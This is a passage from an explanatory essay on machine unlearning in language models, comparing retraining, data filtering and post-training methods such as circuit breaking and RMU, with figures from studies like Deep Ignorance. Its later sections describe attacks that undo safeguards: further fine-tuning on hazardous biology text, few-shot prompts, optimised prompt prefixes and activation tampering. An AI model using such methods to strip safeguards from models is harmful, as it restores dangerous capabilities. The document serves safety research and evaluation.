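Handling several deletion requests in one retraining run would save money, but the law may not allow a company to wait. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Alice asks a company to remove her data, and Bob asks 31 days later. European privacy law gives the company 30 days for each request, so it has to finish removing Alice's data before Bob asks. Retraining Grok 4 within 30 days would take about 340,000 H100s running continuously. A company can make retraining cheaper by training separate models on separate parts of the data, so that a deletion affects only one of them. It has to plan for this before it trains any of the models.

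Outside researchers often couldn't retrain the model even with unlimited money, because they have no access to the training data (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*). Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who introduced the unlearning benchmark *BLUR*, add that it may be impossible to tell which documents gave a model the unwanted behaviour.

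### The price of the filter

Training a filtered model also requires building a filter. To build theirs, O'Brien and colleagues started with more than 15,000 papers that experts had picked as relevant to biological threats. A large language model extracted keywords from these papers, producing a list of 6,178 terms. It also labeled web documents as examples for the classifier that makes the second check.

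The most compute-intensive version, which used the classifier throughout training, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the compute for one training run. About two thirds of this went on preparing examples for the classifier, and much less on running it over the corpus. Using the classifier only in the last phase of training reduced the total to 0.61%.

These percentages slightly understate the cost of filtering. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s (2,880 GPU-hours), or 18% of the time for one training run. The FLOP count leaves out the keyword search, which runs on CPUs, and the time rented GPUs sit idle, which costs as much as the time they are working. Still, this is only around $6,000, and the developer pays it once because the same filtered corpus can be used for every seed.

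Filtering for a new topic could take more effort, because O'Brien and colleagues had a collection of expert-selected papers from an existing benchmark, and most topics have no such collection.

### A smaller model, pretrained twice

Researchers who can't retrain a large model can pretrain a small one twice, once with the target data and once without. Of all the stand-ins, this comes closest to the true counterfactual, because one of the models is trained without the target data from the start. The comparison therefore covers knowledge that a model picks up gradually from many documents, which the other stand-ins mostly miss.

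Two public families of models allow such comparisons without new pretraining. In the Hubble family, Wei and colleagues trained "standard" models on a large collection of English web pages. They trained matching "perturbed" models on the same collection with extra text inserted, including book passages, test questions and biographies of invented people, such as Dora Sloan, a competitive diver from Phoenix, Arizona.

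Because Wei and colleagues added the target text themselves, they know exactly what the forget set is and don't have to rely on an imperfect filter to find it. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions, so that the standard models wouldn't see the same text by accident. The twins' ordinary training text differs slightly because each insertion displaces a little of it, but the insertions make up only 0.08% of the tokens in the 100-billion-token corpus.

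They also randomly chose how often each text would appear: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies are a control group within the perturbed model. A researcher can compare the model's behavior on a biography that appeared 16 times in training with its behavior on a similar one that never appeared, and then check both against the standard model.

The core of the family is eight models. Each is either standard or perturbed, has 1 or 8 billion parameters, and was trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues published these models with their checkpoints (copies saved during training), data and code. The whole project used about 200,000 A100-hours.

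The *Deep Ignorance* family is built around a topic instead of a list of texts. It has one unfiltered model and five filtered ones, with filters of different strictness in the two phases of training. O'Brien and colleagues also released four checkpoints from the end of the first phase, and versions of some models with added safeguards. They explain in their blog post about the project that every setting except the data was the same, so they can attribute a difference in ability to the filter.

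The match is slightly flawed as a test of retrain equivalence. O'Brien and colleagues wanted all models to train on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models went through their shorter corpus slightly more than once. A strict retrained model would have stopped earlier. A bigger problem is that neither family includes repeat runs with only the seed changed, so researchers can't use the published models to measure retraining noise.

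A small pair also can't show how a large model would behave, and the Hubble results give good reasons not to extrapolate. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model, but a given number of copies left a weaker trace in the 500-billion-token corpus than in the 100-billion-token one. A frontier model is larger and trains on more text, so the two effects oppose each other. Some effects may not appear in small models at all. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorise popular books better than obscure ones, because other web pages discuss the popular ones. They saw no noticeable difference in the smaller model and a slight one in the larger.

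No frontier developer appears to have published a pair of frontier models that would settle some of this. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues wrote that some developers reported filtering their training data for safety, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. None had described their methods, how much data they removed or how filtering affected the model's abilities. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the lack of detail to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

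I suspect another, simpler reason is that the unfiltered twin would contain whatever the developer wanted to keep out. O'Brien and colleagues could publish theirs because they filtered out knowledge that is related to biological threats but not dangerous in itself.

### Continued pretraining

Researchers can use less compute by training two branches from a model that has already been through most of its training. One branch trains on text with some new facts mixed in, and the other, which serves as the reference, trains on the same text without them. For a model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, a branch of 50 billion tokens takes about 9% of the compute of a full run, or roughly 1,400 H100-hours.

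The weakness of this design is that the model learns all the target facts late in training. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing by training six 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts included in only part of the run. The finished model memorised more of the texts when they came only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. When they came only in the first quarter, the model had forgotten them by the end. Facts added at the end are therefore more recent and more strongly memorised than most of what a model knows, and an unlearning method may handle them differently.

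The two branches also share everything the model learned before they split. If the first 500 billion tokens already covered virology, the reference branch will contain virology knowledge too, however carefully the researcher filters the last 50 billion.

The *Deep Ignorance* family could help measure how much this matters. None of its finished models combines an unfiltered first phase with a filtered second one, but the unfiltered checkpoint from the end of the first phase is public. Researchers could train that checkpoint on the filtered data for the second phase and compare the result with a model trained on filtered data throughout.

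### Retraining only the fine-tuning stage

TOFU and MUSE use a reference that takes even less compute, a pretrained model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. MUSE's retain set for news has 1.6 million tokens. One pass over it with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 340,000 times less than pretraining a *Deep Ignorance* model. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached, the pass would take two minutes on a single H100.

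This only works if the starting model hasn't seen the data. TOFU's fictional authors and MUSE's recent news articles meet this condition. For a second test, on the Harry Potter books, Lee and colleagues chose a model whose pretraining data did not contain the books.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PEBench*, apply the same idea to models that read both text and images. They generated pictures of 200 invented people, each in 40 different scenes. As the reference, they fine-tuned a "goal model" without the people or scenes to be forgotten. To score how well a model has forgotten a scene, they ask GPT-4 to compare its description with the correct one and with the goal model's. A description that matches the correct one scores 0 and one that matches the goal model's scores 1, so a refusal doesn't automatically score well.

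A reference model that takes little compute to train can still help in judging copied wording as well as answers to questions. When Lee and colleagues gave the retrained model the opening of a BBC article in the forget set, its continuation scored 20.8 out of 100 for overlap with the real text, compared with 58.4 for the original model. A score near 20 is therefore not evidence that a model retains some memory of the article.

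This reference can't show whether a method removes knowledge that a model acquired throughout pretraining. The original and retrained models have the same starting weights and differ only in a short final stage, so a method could pass by undoing a small, recent change. That may not work for a subject that appeared in thousands of pretraining documents and is connected with much else the model learned. Changing the fine-tuning seed also leaves out the variation between pretraining runs, so it probably underestimates retraining noise.

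### A checkpoint from before the data arrived

Developers usually save copies of a model during training. If the novelist's 200 pages came late, a checkpoint saved before them can serve as the reference without extra training. But that checkpoint also lacks all the other data that came later, so a difference between it and the unlearned model may have nothing to do with the novelist. The same problem may explain why TOFU's pretrained model failed the forget-quality test on the two larger forget sets.

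When knowledge is spread across a corpus, there may be no useful checkpoint from before the model saw it. If n documents mention a fact and training takes them in random order, the first one arrives, on average, after a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the run. That is halfway through for one document but only 1% of the way through for 99, and a model that has done 1% of its training is a poor guide to what the finished model would have been without those documents.

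An earlier checkpoint might still help with unlearning. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) tests this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that has to forget 20 TOFU authors. The experiment applies a standard unlearning method to an earlier checkpoint, then adds the resulting weight change to the finished model. This usually worked less well than applying the method directly to the finished model, though the paper's own method, which uses earlier checkpoints differently, did better.

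### No reference at all

Two well-known benchmarks have no reference model. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RWKU, short for Real World Knowledge Unlearning, has 13,131 questions about 200 real celebrities. Both test knowledge that comes from an unknown number of documents in somebody else's training data, so there is no forget set to leave out of retraining.

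These benchmarks can show that a model answers fewer questions than before, but not how many it should answer. On WMDP's four-option questions, the usual target is 25%, the score expected from guessing. Yet the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model got about 35% on a version of the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues had made harder to guess. General biology knowledge, test-taking skill or gaps in the filter could each explain some of the difference, but without a reference model, researchers can't adjust the target for them.

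The problem is worse for questions on the edge of a topic. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which could be used as a weapon. A researcher with a reference model can see how a model trained without the hazardous texts would answer. Otherwise, the benchmark's designer has to decide whether a good unlearned model should know the answer.

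Researchers nonetheless very often evaluate unlearning with questions alone. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 in a public list of work on unlearning in language models. Of these, 82% tested models with one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers, and a few papers used only WMDP.

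The survey doesn't report how many papers compared their results with a retrained model, and there seems to be no newer count. TOFU's popularity is a poor substitute for such a count. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU's questions without its retrained model, and only check whether the unlearned model still gives the original answers.

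## What can a model still know when the data were left out?

A model retrained without the novelist's book can still name her main character because it learned from reviews of the book. Some retrained models can also reproduce a removed passage word for word.

### Copies and patterns

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often models can complete passages that were deleted from their training data. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document. If the model produced the next 25 tokens exactly, they counted the passage as memorised. They then deleted every exact copy of the memorised passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed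 up to 40% of the deleted passages.

One of these passages, from a genealogy website, was about the surname Mienert-barth. The site uses the same sentences for other surnames, so a model can learn the wording from those pages without the deleted one. Liu and colleagues picked some of the surviving passages at random, searched the original training data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every passage they picked.

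A much stricter filter removed any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorised one. The model retrained without those passages completed only about 1% of the memorised passages. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that particular list.

A text can also be present in the data even if no long phrase from it appears there. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models had almost certainly never seen and created as many as 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original exactly after training on the damaged versions. An ordinary retain set is unlikely to contain text like this, but the result shows that a search for matching phrases can't prove that a text is absent.

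### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose one of the novelist's 200 pages says that Ruth is Daniel's grandmother, and no other document says so.

- Retained, from a review: Ruth is Clara's mother.
- Retained, from an interview: Clara is Daniel's mother.
- Removed: Ruth is Daniel's grandmother.

The removed sentence follows from the two retained ones. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a test for cases like this. Let K be the set of facts the model knew before unlearning, U the facts that the method removed, and Ω(K \ U) everything that follows from the remaining facts under a given set of rules. The method has "deeply" unlearned a fact k only if:

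k ∉ Ω(K \ U)

A method that removes only the grandmother sentence fails this test. It would also have to remove one of the two sentences about mothers, though neither was part of the request. A retrained model that learned both of those sentences would fail too, so deep unlearning can be stricter than retrain equivalence.

Most real inferences are less strict. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so it doesn't strictly follow that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but it is a very good guess.

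A model may hold all the necessary facts and still not combine them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models could combine clues scattered over many training documents. Without first writing out any reasoning, models identified an unnamed city as Paris, and models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. Training a reference model shows which inferences a model actually makes, whereas a list of logical rules shows only which ones are possible. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that TOFU and MUSE don't test whether models can recover information by combining clues.

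### The deletion floor

Retained data can also help a model predict a removed example when there is no sentence to copy and no rule to apply. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, studied models that predict the properties of crystals. Swapping one element for another often leaves a crystal's structure nearly unchanged, so databases contain many closely related materials.

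*Data Duplication* (2025), by Ye, Zhu and colleagues, describes an experiment on image classifiers in which some training images had copies or near-copies elsewhere in the training set. Ye and colleagues retrained a classifier without these images but left the copies in place. The retrained classifier correctly labeled 72.2% of the removed images and 67.8% of new ones. The original model had correctly labeled 85.8% of the removed images, so retraining had a large effect, but they attribute the remaining gap between removed and new images to the copies. In another test, the removed images and their copies carried a marker that made the classifier give a particular wrong label. After exact retraining, the marker still worked more than 99% of the time.

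Polat and colleagues define the **deletion floor** as the average loss that retrained models have on a removed record:

Φ = E_{θ ~ Q}[ ℓ(f_θ(x_f), y_f) ]

Q is the distribution of retrained models, x_f describes the removed record, y_f is its true value, f_θ(x_f) is a retrained model's prediction and ℓ is the loss. A low floor means retrained models predict the record well without having seen it.

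The floor is low when the retain set contains a good neighbour. If x_r is a similar record that stayed in the data, with true value y_r, then:

|f_θ(x_f) − y_f| ≤ |f_θ(x_r) − y_r| + |f_θ(x_f) − f_θ(x_r)| + |y_r − y_f|

A model's error on a removed record is at most the sum of its error on a neighbouring record, the difference between its predictions for the two records, and the difference between their true values. If these are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the error on the removed record can't exceed 0.10.

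The floor also limits how badly an unlearned model may do on the record. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and B, and the unlearned model meets the (ε, δ) definition. Its average loss must then satisfy:

e^(−ε) · (Φ − δB) ≤ average loss ≤ e^ε · Φ + δB

The same argument applied to B minus the loss gives another pair of limits, which are tighter when the floor is high. With B = 1, a floor of 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the average loss must be between about 0.08 and 0.12. Raising the average loss to 0.5 with δ = 0 would require an ε of at least ln 5, or about 1.6. The definition would then allow some outcomes to be five times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, which is a very weak guarantee. Squared error has no upper limit, so Polat and colleagues cap it when they apply the result.

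#### Error and influence are different things

For ridge regression, Polat and colleagues can work out the floor exactly. Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The retrained model's error on removed record i is:

r₋ᵢ = sᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), and the floor is Φᵢ = r₋ᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the error on the record when the model is fitted to all the data, with the penalty adjusted slightly because retraining uses one record fewer. The leverage hᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the record pulls the model's prediction towards its own value. Deleting the record changes the prediction by:

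(effect of the adjusted penalty) + hᵢ · sᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

Suppose record A has an error of 0.02 and a leverage of 0.8. Deleting it raises its error to 0.02 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.10 and, leaving the penalty aside, moves its prediction by 0.08. Record B has an error of 0.15 and a leverage of 0.1, so deleting it raises its error to about 0.17 and moves its prediction by only about 0.02. The retrained model predicts A better than B, even though A influenced the original model much more. A low loss after deletion is therefore poor evidence about how much a record mattered.

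Polat and colleagues first varied the number of relatives in artificial data. When they deleted the only member of a family, the median floor was 0.326 times the model's normal test error. With one relative left, it was 0.041, about an eighth as much, and with 15 left, it was 0.020. Because all the families grew together, the data sets with larger families also had more training data, but isolated records in the same data sets kept higher floors throughout.

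They then used 44,344 crystals from the public Materials Project database to predict formation energy, the energy change per atom when a crystal forms from its elements. They deleted the same 200 records, one at a time, from two ridge models.

| | 2,048 features | 8,192 features, weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Median floor, in (eV per atom)² | 0.0324 | 0.0118 |
| Median change in prediction, in eV per atom | 0.0050 | 0.0152 |

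On 104 of the 200 records, the model with more features had both the lower floor and the larger change in prediction.

Without any unlearning, the smaller model had a median loss of 0.93 times the floor. Gradient ascent raised the median loss to 3.08 times the floor and increased the error on new crystals by 8.3%, so the original model was much closer to the retrained one.

These measurements cover simple models with fixed features and one deletion at a time. Polat and colleagues also retrained a neural network 200 times, each time without one crystal. The loss on the removed crystal was almost unrelated to the distance to its nearest neighbour and weakly correlated (0.21) with the difference between the two crystals' true values. They used a single random seed, so this is only weak evidence about how neural networks behave. The definition and the limits on the loss still apply to any model,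 including one trained without the novelist's pages.

### What a filter misses and what it takes by mistake

Without a listed forget set, a developer has to find the documents to remove with a topic filter, and small amounts of missed text can matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this more directly by filtering the Spanish out of a set of English and Spanish children's stories and training small models on what remained. When even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter, the models' loss on Spanish fell quickly.

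The obvious response is to make the filter stricter, but this removes more harmless text. Most filters score each document and remove those that score above a threshold. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold for a corpus of 100,000 documents, 1,000 of which are on the topic.

| Threshold | On-topic documents missed (false negatives) | Harmless documents removed (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
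| High | 300 | 50 |
| Medium | 100 | 300 |
| Low | 20 | 1,247 |

The first two rows are invented. The last row uses the rates that Shilov and colleagues give for the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*. The classifier caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. At those rates, more than half of the removed documents were harmless.

The phrase filters in Liu and colleagues' experiment had the same problem. Filtering out only exact copies removed 0.05% of the training tokens and left up to 40% of the memorised passages recoverable. The five-token filter reduced this to about 1% but removed 31% of the tokens.

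Filtering also changes what the model learns about everything else. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, where biology makes up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained more on each remaining article, about 4% more with the weak filter.

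Both filtered models did better than their unfiltered counterpart on general subjects such as history and geography. The weakly filtered model did worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment, presumably because biology helps with them, although it had trained on all the articles on those subjects. If an unlearned model differs from a filtered one on history questions, the cause may be the filtered model's extra history training rather than the unlearning method.

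A third model could help separate the effect of the missing topic from the effect of repeating the remaining text. It would be trained for the same number of steps on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random.

### Removing documents or single tokens

Filtering is difficult partly because documents mix topics. One page in Rathi and Radford's data is about growing vegetables in water but mentions E. coli and salmonella. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole page, while a token filter can remove just the medical words.

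Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches by trying to keep medical knowledge out of a model without harming its knowledge of biology. They varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained 521-million-parameter models on what was left. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering consistently had lower loss on biology.

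At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, a model trained on document-filtered data predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. With token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. The document classifier was more accurate at its task than the token classifier was at its task, but even a perfect document classifier would leave medical sentences in pages that are mostly about something else.

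Token filtering is sensitive to labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also raises the loss on non-medical text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and their models were small, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

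How the tokens are removed also matters for a reference model. Rathi and Radford tried leaving the medical words in the text but not training the model to predict them. The model still processes those words as context and may learn something from them, so it is a doubtful example of a model that never saw the data. They also tried replacing the words with a placeholder. This hides the words completely, but the model then trains on sentences with missing words, unlike an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

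### What "never trained on it" means

When the forget set is a list of pages, the developer can check that none of them was in the training data. That check doesn't show how much the model knows about their contents. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that retraining removes specific data but can't target the general patterns a model learns from many pieces of data. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman and still have a model that produces pictures resembling him.

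No complete list exists of the texts that belong to a topic, so a model "never trained on biology" is one trained only on text that a particular filter, at a particular threshold, did not recognise as biology. Another developer could reasonably choose a different threshold and get a different reference model, and the same unlearned model might be close to one and far from the other.

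## Do filtered models resist relearning better than unlearned ones?

If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, an unlearned model should recover it much sooner than a filtered model, which has to learn the topic for the first time. Models that never saw the data resisted relearning better in tests on language models, with biology or medicine as the removed topic, and on image classifiers, with a few hundred photographs removed. The advantage ranged from a factor of 1.5 to more than 10. In some other tests, filtering did worse than a post-training method.

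### Two ways of scoring resistance

Researchers can measure relearning by training a model further on text about the removed topic and testing it on that topic at intervals. There are two common ways to turn the results into a score.

One is to fix a **training budget**, say 300 million tokens, and report the model's accuracy or loss when the budget runs out. The other is to count the **tokens to recovery**, which means training until the model predicts new text on the topic as well as the unfiltered model does:

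N(Θ) = the smallest n for which ℓ(Θ, n) ≤ ℓ₀

ℓ(Θ, n) is the loss of model Θ on the topic after n tokens of further training, and ℓ₀ is the loss of the unfiltered model with no further training. The two scores can rank the same models differently, as these invented losses show. The unfiltered model's loss is 2.4.

| Tokens of further training | Unlearned model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
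| 1 million | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 million | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 100 million | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Before any further training, the unlearned model shows far less of the target knowledge than the filtered model. After a million tokens of training, it already shows more. It recovers the knowledge after 10 million tokens, while the filtered model takes 100 million, so the filtered model is ten times as resistant to relearning.

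A score measured after a fixed amount of retraining therefore depends heavily on that amount. Counting the tokens a model needs to recover avoids this problem, but only if the researcher trains the model until it recovers. If training stops sooner, the experiment gives only a lower limit on the number of tokens needed.

On either score, the target for an unlearned model is the resistance of the reference model.

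### The *Deep Ignorance* filters

In *Deep Ignorance* (ICLR 2026), O'Brien and colleagues looked for a safeguard for models with public weights. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, so a safeguard gives little protection if a few minutes of training can undo it.

The full filter has two stages, a keyword list and a classifier that checks the documents the list flags. The list might flag a health notice about coughs and pathogens, for example, but the classifier should let it through.

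For the strictly filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document the keyword list flagged, without a second stage of checking. This removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase of training. The mildly filtered model had the same pretraining data, but in the final phase the classifier checked the flagged documents, and only 4.96% of all documents were removed. They were replaced with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

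The final phase covers only 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, but it matters more than its length suggests because O'Brien and colleagues added extra academic papers to it. They wanted the unfiltered model to do well on the biology test so that the filters would have knowledge to keep out.

Filtering had little visible effect on general knowledge and reasoning. Averaged over four tests, the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, the strictly filtered one 55.5% and the mildly filtered one 57.9%. Each model was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to random variation between training runs.

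### Why the multiple-choice test needed repair

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of biological threats with the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 four-option questions. Random guessing should score 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, presumably because question writers tend to phrase the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones. The unfiltered model scored only 53%.

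A test like this can hide most of a filter's effect. A model that knows no virology but has learned what exam questions tend to look like may still score above 40%, and a researcher could easily mistake that score for evidence of leftover knowledge.

To repair the test, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. Each model still chose correctly at least half the time. All three were right on 405 questions, so the researchers dropped those and kept the other 868.

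| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strictly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Mildly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Both filtered models did worse on the full test than the longest-answer rule. On the guessable questions they still scored about twice chance, although the filters had removed most of the relevant text. The repair is imperfect because a model can also pick the right option without seeing the question if it is the only true statement among the four, so some of the 405 dropped questions may have been fair tests of knowledge.

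In their other repair, they give the model the question without the list of options and compute the probability it assigns to each answer separately, adjusting for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions, since the others need the list of options ("Both A and C", for instance). On this version, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, the mildly filtered one 26.8% and the strictly filtered one 24.4%, which is no better than chance.

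The mildly filtered model seems to have scored lower because it lacked biology knowledge, not because filtering had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained both it and the unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which they had first removed anything on the keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the repaired test, so the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

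### Filtering against circuit breaking

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied **circuit breaking** to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this post-training method disrupts the model's activations on text about the target topic. It trains small add-on weights so that these activations point in a direction unrelated to their original one, while activations on harmless text stay the same. A second version also trains the model against artificial disturbances to its activations designed to bring back the unwanted answers. They chose circuit breaking because an earlier comparison had found it the hardest post-training safeguard to undo.

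Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the repaired multiple-choice test, and filtering did when the model scored each answer separately. Both had similarly small effects on general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them further on text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the model's weights), or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, and the researchers estimated that they outperformed existing post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The longest earlier attack in their survey lasted 3,000 steps and used 1,000 different examples, compared with about 80,000 in this one.

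This result was measured with an attack of one fixed size, which used only about one 1,800th as many tokens as pretraining and took some 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder for an attacker to get, since the WMDP data sets and tests alone cost more than $200,000 to make. But they say nobody knows much about how the effort put into such a data set relates to the damage it can do.

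#### Training on harmless text

O'Brien and colleagues also ran a more telling test of unlearning, repeating the training with ordinary Wikipedia text in place of the text on biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the model answered the biology questions again, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

When a model's score rises after training on biology text, it is hard to tell whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the text. New learning is a much weaker explanation when the text has nothing to do with the questions. The filtered models also serve as a control. If the Wikipedia text had taught the answers, their scores should have risen too, but they didn't. Circuit breaking must therefore have only suppressed knowledge that was still in the model's weights.

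Suppression can also fail by accident. A company that downloads a circuit-broken model and trains it on its own customer-service records could restore the suppressed biology knowledge without intending to or knowing it.

### What went against filtering

Filtering did worse than circuit breaking when the attacker put 16 solved example questions in the prompt, but better on average against prompts that began with an automatically optimised string of text. It also did badly in one of the tampering tests, in which the attacker disturbs the model's activations while it answers. The disturbance was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models scored each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the models' use of test-taking tricks rather than their knowledge of biology, which ought to help with both formats.

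A more serious weakness is that filtered models can use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a different biology paper. When the prompt included the summary, which contained the answer, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered model, but the models with circuit breaking often failed.

This counts against filtering as a way to prevent misuse, because a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. (O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the search tool could also use it without the model.) But we would expect a reference model to be able to use information it is given, since a model trained without the novelist's book can still discuss a chapter that a user pastes into the conversation. The circuit-broken model's failure to use the summary makes it less like a model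 that never saw the data.

Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted attacks that used solved examples or disturbed activations better than models with only one of the two defences, and did about as well against the other attacks. But no model, even with both defences, withstood an attack that combined further training on biology with a relevant passage in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to misinform the model, rather than just leave it ignorant, by adding false biology to its training data. They had another model rewrite the relevant papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and used these versions in the final phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but in the other tests it was more likely to raise the biology scores than to lower them. The researchers suggest that the false papers still made the model familiar with biology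 vocabulary, which helped it guess.

O'Brien and colleagues' results may not apply beyond factual knowledge. In a separate experiment, they attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to train into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that a model needs particular documents to learn how a virus spreads, but can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any collection of human writing.

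### Counting the tokens to recovery

Rathi and Radford used the other measure, tokens to recovery, in their experiments on removing medical knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered text and on text filtered in one of three ways: document filtering, token masking (the medical words stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them) and token removal (a placeholder replaces the medical words).

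For the unlearned model, they applied RMU to the unfiltered model until it stopped getting worse at medical text. They then trained all the models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model had at the start. They tuned the attack separately for each model and counted the fastest recovery, so that no defence would look strong just because the attack was poorly suited to it.

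At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model recovered with the fewest tokens:

| Type of filtering | Tokens to recovery, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as many |
| Token masking | 3 times as many |
| Token removal | 13 times as many |

RMU looked by far the strongest before the attack, with a loss on medical text about three times that of the model with token removal. Most of this difference disappeared within a couple of training steps, whereas the filtered models' losses fell gradually, as expected of models learning something new. Ranking the methods only by their loss after unlearning would have put them in the wrong order.

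#### 13 times or 10 times?

Rathi and Radford also write that filtering is "up to 10×" more robust than unlearning for their largest models, which is too low if 13 is correct. They don't explain the difference, but most likely 10 is rounded to the order of magnitude and 13 is the measured ratio for token removal. Either figure applies only to the most thorough of the three filters. For document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, the advantage was 1.5×.

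The choice of filter therefore mattered more than the choice between filtering and unlearning. Undoing token removal took nearly nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering (13 / 1.5 ≈ 8.7), although both methods produce filtered models. If someone compared an unlearned model's resistance to relearning with a filtered model's, the result could depend mostly on which filtered model they picked.

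#### Why document filtering did so much better in *Deep Ignorance*

A factor of 1.5 is hard to reconcile with the factor of more than ten that O'Brien and colleagues report, since both come from comparing document filtering with post-training methods. Several differences between the experiments could help explain the gap.

The strictness of the filter is probably one reason the two studies differ. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents. Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance false positives against false negatives, and their topic, medicine, is far more widespread. About 77% of their documents contained at least one medical word, but the document classifier flagged only 18% as medical. Most documents with some medical content therefore stayed in the training data, so the filtered model had already read quite a lot of medical text.

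The studies also used different measures. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, while Rathi and Radford measured how well the models predict medical papers. A model can get better at this partly by learning the papers' style, such as their standard headings and stock phrases. The loss that the other models had to match came from the unfiltered model, which had trained on educational web pages and had no extra training on journal articles. A filtered model might therefore reach that loss while still knowing less medicine than the unfiltered model, which would make it look less resistant to relearning than it is.

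The two experiments also differ in unlearning method and model size, so they can't show which of these explanations matters most. The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, and a researcher could learn a lot by applying RMU to the unfiltered one and counting the training tokens it needs to recover the unlearned knowledge.

#### The effect of size

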